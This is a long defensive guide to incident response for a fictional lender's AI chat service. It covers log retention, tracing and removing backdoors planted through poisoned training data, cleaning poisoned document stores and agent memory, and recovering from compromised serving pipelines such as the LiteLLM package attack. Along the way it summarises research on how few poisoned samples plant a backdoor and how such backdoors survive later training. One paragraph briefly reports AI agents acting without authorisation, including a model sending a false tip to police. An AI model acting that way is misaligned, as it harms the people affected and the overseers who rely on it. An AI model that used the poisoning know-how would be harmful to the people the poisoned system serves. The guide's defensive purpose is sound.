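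The models cluster is the most useful to a responder because, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, it describes how each model's weights were produced. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the guidance is expected to change as the technology does. A list compiled by hand once a year would miss 51 of Calder's 52 annual releases, so the release process has to generate the list automatically.

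Calder also needs snapshots, which are saved copies of its models, training sets and documents. It should keep more than one, because a snapshot that seems clean may have problems nobody has found yet. If a model takes 16 GB, a week's transcripts 1 GB and the document store 0.5 GB, a year of weekly models and training sets and daily copies of the store would take about 1.1 TB. Calder should also keep the publisher's original weights, because if the poison arrived early, it may have to start from them and retrain on the clean weeks. CoSAI also advises backing up the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that search software uses to match documents to questions, and regularly testing that the backups can be restored.

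### How long to keep the logs

Calder handles 2 million requests a day. At 6 KB per log entry, that produces 12 GB of logs a day, or 2.16 TB over 180 days. Storing that much costs about $43 a month at an illustrative price of $0.02 per GB a month. Fast search would cost more, but the price of storage is not a good reason to delete logs early.

A 6 KB log entry has room for the question, the answer and the document IDs, but not for the documents. If each entry also contained the full text of five 10 KB documents, 180 days of logs would take about 20 TB. Recording which version of each document the model read, and keeping every version once in the snapshots, takes much less space. Daily snapshots would miss a note that an attacker adds in the morning and deletes in the afternoon, so the store should keep every edit.

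Whether 180 days is long enough depends on how late the team discovers an attack. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by Mitiga's co-founder, describes three delays from 2026. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. A company that kept logs for 30 days would have lost its records of the start of all three incidents, while 180 days would have been long enough to keep them. However, these incidents involved agents acting without authorisation, which left traces in other people's systems from the first day.

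A dormant backdoor can take longer to find. Suppose an attacker plants transcripts on day 0 and Calder discovers the backdoor on day 210. Its logs reach back only to day 30, so the conversations in which the attacker planted the text are gone, along with the first weeks of answers from the poisoned models. Calder can still find the transcripts in its saved training sets and use the manifests to list the affected models, but it can't see what else the attacker tried in that first month, or whether and on which accounts he tested the trigger.

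Keeping every log for two years would solve this problem and take only 8.8 TB of storage, but the logs contain a lot of other people's confidential information.

### Prompts that contain personal data

Borrowers tell a lender about lost jobs, divorces and illnesses, so two years of stored conversations would be a valuable target for an attacker. Privacy law may also forbid keeping them that long. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, lets organisations keep identifiable personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. AWS accepts that some companies will choose not to store prompts, and treats this as a business decision. Storing none would be a mistake for Calder, because an attack through the chat window consists almost entirely of text, and there are several ways to keep enough of that text.

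Tiered retention gives each kind of record its own lifetime. About 5.5 KB of each log entry is text, and the other 0.5 KB consists of times, IDs and version numbers. Calder could divide its records like this:

| Record | Volume | Lifetime | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | 11 GB a day | 30 days open, then sealed until day 180 | Security analysts; two people together once sealed |
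| Request details without text | 1 GB a day | 2 years | Security analysts |
| Conversations in an open case | Varies | Until the case closes | The case team |
| Manifests, lineage and change logs | Very small | As long as any descendant model runs | Security and machine-learning engineers |

Under this scheme, a team that finds a backdoor on day 210 lacks the text of the attacker's conversations, but it knows which account the attacker used, which model answered and which other accounts behaved similarly. The team also needs a way to pause the deletion job as soon as it suspects an incident, because each day of normal deletion destroys another day of evidence.

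Redacting personal details before storage can also remove evidence. A tool that masks every account number in Calder's logs would mask the attacker's false one, and nobody could tell which customers had received it. It is better to replace each number with a code that is always the same for that number. Analysts can then find every conversation with the false number without seeing any customer's real one. The codes must depend on a secret key, because a computer can quickly hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and find the one that matches an ordinary hash.

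The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests that organisations unable to store full prompts could keep a hash of each one with the time, user and model. Hashes use very little space and expose little, but they are nearly useless as a substitute for the text against prompt injection, because they only let an analyst check whether somebody sent exactly the same text again. Changing a comma produces a different hash, and nobody can search the hashes for a phrase.

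Sealed access means keeping the text but making it difficult to open. OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with sensitive data store prompts and answers separately from the ordinary logs, which then contain only a reference to them. Calder can encrypt that separate store, require two people to open it and record every use. If one of the two must be the lawyer, who is unavailable before seven in the morning, nobody can open the store during an overnight attack. For a declared incident, the on-call engineer and the deputy commander should be able to open the conversations they need, and the lawyer can review what they opened the next day.

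### Controls that must already work

To stop an attack, the on-call engineer needs controls she can operate from her own account at 3 a.m. Besides key revocation and rollback, CoSAI's framework mentions disabling tools and standardising fallback modes. The Isle of Man's centre adds that containment should be reversible. Calder needs at least four controls, and each can fail even if it looks complete in a written plan.

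- Key revocation cuts off a stolen credential. On paper, the plan tells the engineer to revoke the chat software's key. When she does, payments stop as well, because somebody reused the key for the payment system two years ago. The attacker may also stay connected, since many systems exchange a key for a temporary pass that remains valid after the key is gone. Calder needs a separate key for each service, an up-to-date list of what uses it, and a way to cancel temporary passes.
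- Per-feature off switches let the team disable one tool, one document source or file uploads while the rest of the chat keeps working. Some plans list switches that nobody has built, so the engineer's only real choice is to close the whole chat. In other cases the switch hides a button on the website while the API still accepts the same request. The gateway or the tool itself has to enforce the switch. A read-only setting is useful too, because customers can still look up their loans while nobody can change them through the chat.
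- A promotion freeze stops new models from reaching production. If the freeze is only an email asking engineers not to release anything, the scheduled job will still train and promote a model at the weekend. A server that restarts may also load whatever the registry has marked as latest. The registry must refuse the change and keep each server on a named version. It also needs an exception for the repaired model, with a named person who can approve it, or the freeze will delay the recovery.
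- A fallback keeps some service running when the main model can't be trusted. An older model is the usual choice, but it may be missing a package, as in the rollback drill described earlier, or descend from the same poisoned week. It will also repeat the false account number if it reads the same poisoned help note. Passing the conversations to clerks won't work at night, when the chat receives 18,000 requests an hour. Calder should keep an older model loaded on a server with enough capacity and a saved copy of the documents, and behind that a fixed page with repayment details that no model writes.

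## Responding to poisoned training data and document stores

If one help note appears in all 90 conversations with the false account number, Calder's engineer can remove the note from the document store, and the false answers should soon stop. If instead the conversations share no document, but the customer asked for a "settlement letter" in nearly all of them, the false number probably comes from the model's weights. The weights have no entry to delete, so the response will take days.

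The procedure for poisoned training data has eight steps.

1. Confirm the signal. The engineer replays the conversations on the same model version, with the approved system prompt and with document search switched off. If the false number still appears, the documents aren't the cause.
2. Freeze training and promotion. The weekend's run would start from the suspect model and pass the problem on to the next version. A mistaken freeze only leaves Calder with a model that is a week out of date, so she should freeze on suspicion. She also moves customers to the fallback.
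3. Preserve data and weights. She copies the suspect models, their training sets and source indexes, and pauses the deletion of logs. Nobody cleans anything before this is done.
4. Trace affected versions. The manifests show which models descend from the suspect data.
5. Test for backdoors. Engineers try the suspected trigger on each of those versions, and on an older one that should be clean.
6. Choose a remedy. The options are rollback, retraining without the suspect data, further fine-tuning and unlearning.
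7. Verify. The repaired model has to pass the tests that the poisoned one failed, as well as the normal evaluation.
8. Restore. Calder closes the gap that let the poison in, moves customers over gradually and then lifts the freeze.

### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. Researchers used to measure poison this way, which suggested that models trained on more data were safer. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. The documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, producing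 gibberish after a trigger phrase and writing normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. The trigger raised the score by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text.

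Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to Calder's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when the request included a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German at a trigger, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three data set sizes they tried. To get 250 transcripts into one of Calder's weekly sets, an attacker would need about 36 support conversations a day, or one in every 800 conversations.

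The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get 250 of them past a real developer's filters. Their backdoors produced simple behaviours, gibberish and language switching, and a more complex backdoor may need more examples. They also didn't establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic versions of the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

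In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed the last two questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor survived the clean training. Given 32 tries at each test prompt, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text from the target's own environment, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

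Those results required poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, using only the weaker trigger, and the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can survive clean training, but much weaker evidence that a few hundred documents could make an agent take harmful actions. Success rose with model size, though the team lacked the resources to test whether that continues beyond 4 billion parameters. Calder's own fine-tuning may therefore leave a backdoor in the publisher's weights intact.

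### When a scan raises the alarm

The first sign of poisoning may come from a scan of the training data, before any customer is harmed. Suppose a week's 200,000 transcripts include 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 225 poisoned transcripts and about 1,998 clean ones, or 2,223 in total, and misses 25. Only about one flag in ten is correct, and reading all the flagged transcripts would take 74 hours at two minutes each. The detector would flag about 2,000 transcripts in a week with no attack, so the total is only weak evidence of one, because a slight change in how customers write could also explain the extra flags.

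CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned training data has two working steps. First, a program checks the data for shifts and odd labels. The sample settings specify a single file and treat any item that scores above 0.85 as anomalous. Then a person reviews the scores and confirms how likely poisoning is, and the playbook ends there regardless of what the reviewer concludes.

This would go wrong quickly at Calder. The reviewer would receive 2,223 transcripts without guidance on how many to read. No step freezes the weekend's training, so if the scan ran on Thursday, training would start long before she finished. Scanning only this week's file would also miss poisoned transcripts that arrived in May. The team couldn't check labels, because support transcripts have none. The team can't interpret the 0.85 threshold until it has measured how many clean and poisoned transcripts exceed it, which requires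 planting samples in a test pipeline.

CoSAI does class this as a detection playbook and lists containment and recovery measures elsewhere in the framework. The playbook is also easy to fix, because it is written in CACAO, an open standard for machine-readable procedures that has steps for testing a condition and for starting another playbook. Calder could freeze promotion as soon as the scan raises an alarm, then have the reviewer read 50 random flagged transcripts, which takes less than two hours. If one in ten flagged transcripts is poisoned and she can recognise them, the chance that she sees none is about 0.5%. Calder would then start the response playbook if she confirmed a case, or lift the freeze if she found none.

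The 25 missed transcripts are a bigger worry than the false alarms. An equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results gives an attack success rate of about 65% for 25 poisoned examples among 200,000. This is at best a rough guide, since they tested no more than 100,000 clean examples and GPT-3.5-turbo needed at least twice as many poisoned ones. Still, Calder can't assume that leaving 25 in is safe.

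Calder can discard all 2,223 transcripts without reading them and lose 1.1% of the week's data. It could also lower the detector's threshold. If the detector then caught 99% of the poison and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, Calder would discard about 20,200 transcripts and leave two or three poisoned ones. But people who write unusually, perhaps because English is their second language, would be overrepresented among the discarded transcripts, and the model might get worse at helping them.

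### Tracing the versions and the source

Suppose the poisoned transcripts entered the training set in week 18, in early May, and Calder notices the false number in week 31. Once Calder knows which transcripts were poisoned, it can use the manifests to identify the 14 affected versions, because every run starts from the previous week's model. Tracing the false number back to those transcripts is harder, and Calder needs to do it before it can retrain.

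The harm is often the best clue to which transcripts were poisoned. Calder's cleaning job strips account numbers from transcripts, so the attacker must have written the number in a form that the job doesn't recognise, perhaps in words. An engineer can search the saved training sets for that form in minutes. The source index then shows which account wrote each match, and the team can list everything those accounts wrote to find transcripts that both the search and the detector missed. If ten accounts wrote all 250 poisoned transcripts, the list will include the missing 25. If the attacker opened a new account for each conversation, the team has to look for other links, such as shared devices or sign-up dates.

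If the harm offers no such clue, the team can leave out part of the data, train again and check whether the bad answer persists. Splitting the transcripts into random halves would fail because each half would contain about 125 poisoned ones, probably enough to create the backdoor on their own. The poisoned transcripts need to be in the same group. *Poison Forensics*, a 2022 paper by Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, does this by grouping training examples according to their effect on the model and discarding clean groups until the poisoned examples remain. Each round still requires more training or an approximation of it.

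In a document store, elimination takes seconds. The log lists five documents for each false answer, so the engineer can replay the question five times, leaving out a different document each time. If two notes contain the number, leaving out either one won't change the answer, so she should also try each document alone. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) and *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) both address the problem of finding the texts behind a bad answer.

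### Testing for a backdoor

A team that suspects a particular trigger can test it with little compute. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with 2,500 documents activated on only 1.4% of prompts when each was tried 32 times. To have a 95% chance of detecting a backdoor that weak, a tester needs about 213 different prompts, or 6,816 answers, which is the number of customer requests Calder serves in five minutes.

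A team with no suspected trigger can't find the real one by guessing. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion three-word phrases, and trying each once at Calder's normal rate would take nearly 1,400 years. Guessing a similar phrase doesn't help much, because the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. In some of their experiments, freshly poisoned models did react to some similar phrases, but this soon stopped when training continued on clean data. The first affected version, from week 18, may therefore be easier to probe than the current one, which is a good reason to preserve it.

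Testers should also test the version of the model that customers use. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor barely showed after pretraining and emerged only when the models learned to follow a chat format. A check of the publisher's raw weights could therefore miss such a backdoor.

Several kinds of scanner are designed to find backdoors without guesswork. Some look for odd text in the input, some reconstruct likely triggers from suspicious parts of the network, and others use a classifier trained to tell poisoned models from clean ones. The first kind raises false alarms because real data is full of odd text, and it has almost nothing to detect when the trigger is an ordinary phrase like "settlement letter". Looking inside the model can help once the team knows what to look for. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025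 in which disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, suppressed a backdoor.

In June 2026, Bouger and colleagues still described methods for detecting and removing backdoors as computationally intensive. They noted that removal typically requires the trigger, a clean reference model or a lot of computing. Calder's week 17 model could plausibly serve as the reference. Engineers can give it and the suspect model the same prompts and study where the answers differ, but this reveals only differences that the prompts happen to bring out. A scanner's finding is worth following up, but nobody should release a suspect model because a scan found nothing.

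A clean test of the current model doesn't show that earlier versions were clean either. In one fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. Calder trains on twice as many every week, so a backdoor from May could have misled customers and vanished by June. But the false number was still appearing in week 31, which suggests the attacker may have kept adding transcripts, so the engineer should search every training set since week 18.

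### Choosing a remedy

The table compares the four remedies for Calder, assuming that a weekly run takes five hours and costs $300. All these figures are illustrative.

| Remedy | Time and cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to week 17 | Minutes, but 14 weeks of updates are lost | High if no poison arrived before week 18 |
| Retrain from week 17 without the suspect data | 14 runs, 70 hours, $4,200 | High if very little poison is left in the data |
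| Fine-tune the week 31 model further on clean data | One run, 5 hours, $300 | Low: the backdoor may weaken without disappearing |
| Unlearn the poison | Hours of computing, possibly weeks of engineering | Low to moderate, and only for triggers that the team can test |

Calder should roll back immediately and retrain while the older model serves customers. If the engineers aren't sure when the poison first arrived, they can go back further, losing only one week of updates for each extra week. The earliest version they can return to is the publisher's original weights. Rebuilding all 31 versions from those weights, starting with week 1, would take 155 hours and cost $9,300, which is still affordable. If the publisher's weights contain the backdoor, rolling back and retraining won't remove it, and Calder probably needs a different base model.

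*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that retraining, normally the gold standard for making a model forget something, fails when unidentified poison stays in the data and brings the trigger back. At Calder, that poison would be the 25 missed transcripts. Calder should therefore err on the side of discarding too much, including everything from the suspect accounts and everything the detector flagged. If all the poison arrived in week 18, Calder could drop that whole week and lose only a fourteenth of the data.

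Evidence is mixed on whether further fine-tuning removes backdoors. Besides the experiment with 100,000 clean examples, Souly and colleagues used German questions with English answers to fine-tune the GPT-3.5-turbo model that switched to German. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived several stages of clean training, and a short run of clean training by Bouger and colleagues had no effect on theirs.

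These results may be compatible. In the two successful cases, the poison entered during fine-tuning, and the clean training was either long or taught the exact opposite of the backdoor. Calder's poison also entered during fine-tuning, so its chances are better than average. But Calder would have to trust that no second trigger exists, and it has little reason to take that risk when retraining costs $4,200. Further fine-tuning makes more sense for a company that has lost its old training sets.

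Unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain data from a trained model. Ideally, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the result is equivalent to a model retrained without that data. Pawelczyk and colleagues reached a negative conclusion in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). Later results are more encouraging but still uneven. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on a small image classifier, assuming that the defender had already identified the poison. Success still varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for a defender who has found only part of the poison. It reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with the method they built on.

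Bouger and colleagues' results are the most relevant because they worked with language models. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. Twenty training steps were usually enough to suppress the chosen backdoor, and sometimes this suppressed others too. For example, removing the backdoor that switched Llama 3.1 8B to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. The researchers suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoor and later remove it, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's.

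Calder shouldn't count on that. Backdoors that made the model produce a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, and a false account number is more like a fixed sentence than a change of language. Unlearning is more promising against a trigger the team already knows. If the older model can't handle the traffic, training the model to ignore "settlement letter" could be a useful stopgap, provided someone tests the result and the retraining still goes ahead.

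### Verifying and restoring

Passing the backdoor test is evidence that the repair worked only if the poisoned model fails the same test, so engineers should run it on both the poisoned week 31 model and the repaired one. If the repaired model answers 3,000 prompts that contain the trigger and never gives the false number, Calder can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. That bound applies only to that trigger and to similar prompts.

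Calder can add a safeguard against this harm that works even if a backdoor remains. The gateway can check every account number in an answer, including numbers written in words, against a list of Calder's own accounts and block any that isn't on it. Hu and colleagues recommend the same approach for agents. An agent has to issue a command to do damage, whatever the trigger, so software can screen commands before they run and a person can approve the risky ones.

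CoSAI advises restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and leadership's approval at key stages. If Calder first sends 1% of requests, or 20,000 a day, to the repaired model and it still gives false answers at the old rate of one in 200, about 100 would appear on the first day. Before the next training run, somebody also has to fix the cleaning job so that it recognises account numbers written in words, or the attacker can repeat the attack. Calder should keep the 14 affected versions as evidence but withdraw their approval in the registry so that no server can load them.

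### Why a document store is easier to repair

Now suppose the 90 conversations do share a help note. Removing it changes the next answer, and the engineer can check this in seconds by asking the question again. She can also read the note, see who edited it and compare it with yesterday's copy, none of which is possible with a pattern spread across billions of parameters. If she no longer trusts the search index, she can rebuild it from all 50,000 documents in about eight minutes, at 100 documents a second.

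CoSAI's sample playbooks are more complete for document stores than for training data. Three deal with poisoned stores or agent memory (notes an AI agent saves for later use), and all three include containment and clean-up. One covers an attack that changes only a document's tags, the labels that help a search rank it, so a reviewer who checks only the title and description will notice nothing. In the research CoSAI summarises, attackers found it easier to push popular items down the results than to promote obscure ones. At Calder, an attacker could use this method to hide the correct repayment note instead of adding a false one. The playbook calls for removing the item from the search index, having a person review the tags and then rebuilding the index.

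None of the three playbooks includes a step to test whether the clean-up worked before closing the incident, although CoSAI asks for such tests elsewhere in the framework. The playbook for tags also has no step for saving a copy of the tags before the reviewer changes them. A team that adopts these playbooks should add both steps.

Deleting the note doesn't remove everything that came from it. The table lists the places where the false number could survive at Calder.

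| Place | Why the false number may remain | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The index stores embeddings and often pieces of the text, and may keep them after the file has gone | Delete every piece by document ID, or rebuild the index |
| Cached answers | The software may save answers to common questions and reuse them | Clear every answer saved since the note arrived |
| Open conversations | The model rereads earlier messages, including its own false answer | End the affected sessions and correct the answer |
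| Agent memory | An agent may have saved the number in its own words | Delete the records from every session that read the note |
| Copies and backups | The fallback server and the snapshots may contain the note | Remove it from live copies and mark the affected snapshots |
| Training data | Customers may repeat the number to clerks, whose transcripts go into the weekly set | Exclude those transcripts before the next run |

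Agent memory is probably the hardest of these to clean. CoSAI describes an attack called MINJA, in which an outsider with no special access asks harmless-looking questions that lead an agent to save misleading reasoning in its memory. The agent later retrieves this reasoning when another user asks about a particular subject, such as a patient or product. Standard evaluations miss the problem unless they include a question about that subject. Searching the memory for the attacker's words may also find nothing, because the agent wrote the record itself. Each memory record therefore needs the ID of the session that created it, so that the team can list everything from a suspect session.

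Under CoSAI's playbook for this attack, the team suspends access to the affected part of the memory, has analysts compare the records with earlier harmless ones, and then deletes or relabels the bad ones. If the attack has affected how the agent plans its work, the team resets or retrains the agent. Elsewhere CoSAI lists resetting memory and purging conversation history as containment measures. Both are fast but destroy evidence unless the team makes a copy first.

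The team should clean these places in the order in which the false number spread, starting with the note, then its index entries, then cached answers and open conversations, and finally the memory records. If the team clears the cache while the note is still in the index, the next customer's question will put the false answer back. Similarly, an agent can save the number to memory again from a conversation that is still open. If the note was live when the last weekly set closed, the number may already have reached the model's training data, and the engineer also has to start the eight steps for poisoned weights.

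## Responding to a compromised inference pipeline

The false account number could have a third source: something between the model and the customers that changes the answers. Suppose Calder's engineer replays the 90 conversations several times on a separate machine, with the same model version, system prompt and documents, and every answer is correct, but customers still receive the false number. Then this is probably the source, and cleaning the document store or the training data won't stop it.

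The logs can narrow the search. If the serving software recorded the correct number and the gateway sent the false one, somebody has altered the gateway. If the false number comes from only one of Calder's four servers, that server may be running a different model file or altered software.

### What each part gives an attacker

An attacker could take over any of seven parts of Calder's pipeline: the model file, registry, gateway, serving software, packages, orchestration software and cloud credentials. vLLM and Triton are common choices for serving software. Packages are code libraries that other programs load. Orchestration software, such as Kubernetes or Ray, assigns programs to machines. Cloud credentials are the keys and temporary passes that let programs use storage and other services.

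| Part | Read prompts | Alter answers | Steal weights | Reach other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Yes, if the gateway or serving software loads it | Yes, in the same case | Yes, on a model server | With any key on the machine |
| Model file | No | Yes | No | Only through the model's tools |
| Registry | No | Yes, when a server next loads a model | Yes, every version | The servers that load its files |
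| Serving software | Yes | Yes | Yes | With the server's permissions |
| Gateway | Yes | Yes | No | With its keys for tools and outside models |
| Orchestration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every machine it manages |
| Cloud credentials | If they open the logs | If they can change servers or the registry | If they open the model storage | Everything their permissions cover |

The row for the model file applies to files that store only numbers, like the safetensors file in Calder's manifest. Some older formats can also contain code that runs when the server loads the model, so a swapped file in one of those formats is as dangerous as a malicious package.

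An intruder in the gateway could read about 83,000 of Calder's requests an hour. Stealing the 16 GB weights file is quicker, taking about two minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but easier to notice. At 2 KB per answer, Calder sends customers only 4 GB of text a day, so an alert on outgoing data volume should catch the theft unless the attacker spreads it over weeks.

Cloud credentials are the hardest to judge because their value depends on permissions that nobody may have reviewed for years. CoSAI describes the 2019 breach of Capital One, in which an attacker obtained the temporary credentials of a firewall that had far more access than it needed. The credentials gave access to more than 700 storage areas, and the attacker took personal data on over 106 million people. The bank had logged this activity but learned of the breach from an outsider.

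### From isolation to a clean restart

The procedure has six steps. Calder's customers use a fallback until the last one.

1. Isolate. The engineer stops the gateway from sending requests to the suspect server and blocks the server's network connections, but leaves it switched on.
2. Capture short-lived evidence. She copies the server's memory, its lists of running programs and open connections, and its temporary files. The disk can wait until last.
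3. Revoke credentials. Working from a clean machine, she cancels every key and temporary pass that the server could have read.
4. Check weights and configuration. She compares the files on a copy of the disk with the hashes in the signed manifest, and the settings with their last approved versions.
5. Rebuild. She sets up new servers from clean images, which are saved copies of a complete system, and doesn't try to repair the old ones.
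6. Return traffic in stages. The rebuilt servers take a small share of requests first.

Orchestration software can interfere with the first two steps. Kubernetes may restart a program that stops responding, which deletes the program's temporary files. If the container image is compromised, the new copy will be too. The engineer therefore has to exempt the suspect server from automatic restarts and deletion before disconnecting it, ideally with a single command prepared in advance.

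In the third step, she should cancel every key that the server could read, even those that show no sign of misuse, because the attacker may be saving some for later. She should put the replacements only on rebuilt servers. If the attacker still controls a machine, he will get any new key she puts on it.

The responder should compute the model file's hashes on a different machine, because an attacker who controls the server can make its tools report false ones. At 500 MB a second, this takes about half a minute for a 16 GB model. If the hashes match the signed manifest, the file on the disk is the approved one, but the server answers from a copy in memory, which malicious software can change. The responder should also check the settings, because a new line in the system prompt or the gateway's routing rules can do as much harm as a swapped model. If the attacker could have reached the signing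 key, the manifest is suspect, and the responder needs hashes from a copy that was offline at the time.

CoSAI recommends running penetration tests and trying to reproduce the attack before the sixth step. Calder can also check that the old keys no longer work and that the new servers contact only the addresses they need. Sending 1% of requests to the rebuilt servers first, as with a repaired model, would soon expose altered answers. But it can't reveal an intruder who only reads prompts, so someone also has to watch the outgoing connections.

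### Evidence first or containment first

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights and the database behind the document search. Bradley Smith of BeyondTrust, which sells access-control software, told the trade outlet SC Media that teams now have minutes to contain an attack and will lose if they investigate first. He wants companies to approve containment actions in advance so that software can take them without waiting for a person.

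Smith and CoSAI disagree less than they seem to, because Smith objects to investigating first, which can take days, while CoSAI asks only for a copy first, which may take seconds or minutes. CoSAI also doesn't follow its own order consistently. Its sample playbook for stolen cloud credentials isolates the server and revokes the keys as soon as monitoring detects an attack. Analysts receive the logs afterwards, and the playbook has no step for making a forensic copy.

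Smith's claim about minutes is true of only some attacks. In the breach of Hugging Face described below, the attacker needed up to 13 hours to gain administrator rights, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. That would have left plenty of time to copy a disk. But a package that steals keys as soon as it is installed may finish before any alert. Isolating the machine is then too late to protect the keys, so responders have to revoke them.

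How much evidence the team loses depends on how it contains the attack. Blocking a server's connections destroys little evidence if the server stays on. Revoking a key destroys almost none, though it may warn the attacker. Restarting or deleting the server wipes its memory, so the team has to copy the memory first.

While an attack is doing harm, Calder should isolate the compromised server first and copy its memory immediately afterwards. At night, each of Calder's four servers handles about 75 requests a minute. Copying 256 GB of memory at 1 GB a second takes just over four minutes, and the intruder could read about 320 more requests if the server stayed in service during the copy. Isolating the server first takes perhaps ten seconds, in which time the intruder could read about a dozen.

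Copying evidence before cutting off the server makes more sense when the harm has stopped or the intruder seems inactive. It can also be right when the intruder probably controls other machines that the team hasn't found. Cutting off one server would alert the intruder, who could then hide or wipe the rest, so the team may do better to map the intruder's access quietly and then remove all of it at once. The incident commander should set a time limit on the delay, perhaps an hour, and end it early if data starts to leave.

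Automatic snapshots remove much of the remaining conflict. The alert that isolates a server can immediately start a copy of its disk, and hourly copies also show what the server looked like before the attack. Keeping 24 full copies of four 100 GB disks would take 9.6 TB and cost Calder about $190 a month at the storage price used earlier, or less if it saved only the changes. Disk snapshots don't include memory, so someone still has to copy that. Because snapshots contain prompts and keys, and an intruder with cloud credentials may try to delete them, they belong in a separate account with the same access rules as the logs.

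### The LiteLLM package, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives programs access to hundreds of language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it with credential-stealing code on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's founders (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC. The second came at 10:52, and a computer at FutureSearch downloaded it six minutes later (FutureSearch, 2026). Nobody there had asked for LiteLLM, but another tool depended on it. An engineer investigating a frozen laptop exposed the attack. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) attributes the crash to a mistake in the malware, which kept starting new copies of itself. Without that mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

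The attackers also interfered with the response. Integrity360 reports that at 12:44 they flooded the public bug report with spam and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". A responder who saw only the closed report might have taken it for a false alarm, so teams should follow at least one source of warnings that the project's own accounts can't edit.

First-hand accounts disagree about how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first user report at 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital (2026) gives the time of the quarantine as 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure is probably the most accurate, but a team looking for affected machines should search from the first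 upload until 16:00, by which time LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages. Searching a few extra hours of logs takes little work, and missing one machine could leave a stolen key in use.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, well above the 40,000 reported in InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of victims. PyPI also estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version available.

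Suppose Calder had built its gateway on LiteLLM in this way. With one build a week at a random time, the chance of hitting a window of 2 hours 32 minutes is about 1.5%. But if automated tests rebuild the software 40 times a day, about four builds would fall inside it. Test machines often have working keys, so an attacker could use a key stolen from a test to get in even if the production servers were clean.

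The safe response was to rebuild each affected machine and replace every credential on it, because uninstalling the package wasn't enough. NHS Digital warned that the malware could survive a reboot and that it ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if no program used LiteLLM.

LiteLLM took six days to recover. It paused new releases, and by 27 March it had published the hashes of the earlier releases it had audited. On 30 March it issued a clean version from a rebuilt release system, according to its *Security Update* (2026). Until then, companies that used LiteLLM had to stay on an audited older version or replace their gateway.

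PyPI recommends two defences against such attacks. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, so a build can't pick up a new version by accident. A cooldown makes the installer reject any release less than, say, three days old. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions within hours and those of a second package, telnyx, in 3 hours 42 minutes, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked both. But a cooldown delays urgent security fixes too, so those need an exception.

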